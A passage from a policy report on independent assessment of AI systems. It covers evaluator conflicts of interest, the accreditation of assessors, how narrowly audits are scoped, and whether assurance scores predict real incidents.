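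Outsiders may struggle to check whether an evaluator meets such conditions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to real evaluation projects using public documents. Contract terms were secret, so the researchers had to judge independence from visible signs. They also warn that the standard fits some of their cases imperfectly. Three people settled each judgement by consensus, and the paper does not report how often they initially disagreed. Evaluators could make these checks easier by publishing who paid them, how much of their income came from that client and who had the final say over the report.

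An assessor who hopes to work for an AI company may not want to embarrass it. A rule could therefore require a cooling-off period between the two jobs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that such rules limit people's careers and make evaluators harder to recruit. That is a serious drawback in a field with few qualified people. For evaluators who work inside a developer, the paper suggests having colleagues who don't work there review the findings periodically.

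One of RiskRubric's scoring providers helped to write the rules for its own work. Tarre (2026), in *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring*, reports that the chief executive of Tumeryk, the provider, co-wrote the concept paper for the new version and helped to develop its scoring method. This overlap isn't evidence of bias, and people who build scanners know what is practical. The rules that Catteddu lists cover a scanner's own products but don't require it to disclose payments from other companies it rates.

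### Accredited auditors and badly chosen questions

Accreditation means that an outside body has checked an assessor's competence and impartiality. Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited assurance, argues that AI needs accredited assessors. The White House Accord requires outside assessment but doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of assessors' work.

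Her argument is sound despite her financial interest, because a buyer who can't judge an assessor's competence needs someone else to judge it. She also accepts that expensive requirements could shut out small developers, and that neither technical testers nor traditional auditors have all the skills the work needs.

Britain has been trying to build such a profession. In its 2025 roadmap, DSIT planned to bring organisations together to develop a voluntary code of ethics for assessors and define the skills they need, as a step towards professional certification. It noted that independent firms were still a small part of the assurance market and faced many barriers. The government that published the roadmap has since left office, so these plans may change.

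The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the main sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most or protect AI companies more than the public. For example, New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

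Accreditation wouldn't have solved that problem. An accredited firm hired to check only whether the fraud tool treats men and women equally could do that flawlessly without examining wrongful suspensions. The welfare department should therefore set the scope before it hires an assessor, and ask claimants' groups what the assessment should cover.

### Whether any score predicts incidents

Assessors can agree on a score that measures the wrong thing. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) had four raters sort the requirements of the EU's AI Act into categories, and they agreed well (kappa = 0.69). The paper cautions that agreement among people with similar professional backgrounds shows that they are consistent but not that their interpretation is correct.

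Assessors can agree on a score simply because it rates every project the same. Huang and colleagues tested a very strict version of their rules, in which the weakest relevant control decided the result, and all five projects got the worst possible score. Strengthening several controls made no difference. Two assessors would probably agree on such a score every time, but it couldn't help anyone choose between projects.

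The best test of validity would be whether systems with worse scores later cause more harm. No published study appears to show this for any AI assurance score. Huang and colleagues state that their framework doesn't predict how often incidents will happen.

The nearest evidence comes from *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had previously disclosed. In about half of the incidents, no company involved had disclosed that type of risk. The true share may be higher, because the study counted a risk as disclosed even if a company had described it only in general terms. Disclosures aren't risk scores, but a framework that relied on a company's own list of risks would probably have similar gaps.

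Testing a score against incidents would take a lot of data. Suppose 4 per cent of low-scoring systems and 2 per cent of high-scoring ones cause a serious incident each year. Researchers would need about 1,140 systems in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference within a year. Systems that fail an assessment may also never be used, so nobody would learn whether they would have caused harm.

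Classifying incident records also requires judgement. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 AI incidents involving children. Raters independently classified a sample of 150 and agreed acceptably on the type of harm, but only moderately on what had gone wrong. A study that linked low security scores to security failures would depend on the labels for what had gone wrong, which are less certain.

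Studying smaller, more frequent harms would give an answer sooner. The welfare tool might wrongly suspend 1,000 people a year, and many of them will appeal. If twenty departments recorded their tools' scores before launch and then counted overturned suspensions, they could see within a year or two whether tools with poor explanations did more harm. They would have to allow for differences in how easily claimants can appeal, because making appeals difficult would reduce the number of overturned suspensions and make a tool look safer than it is.
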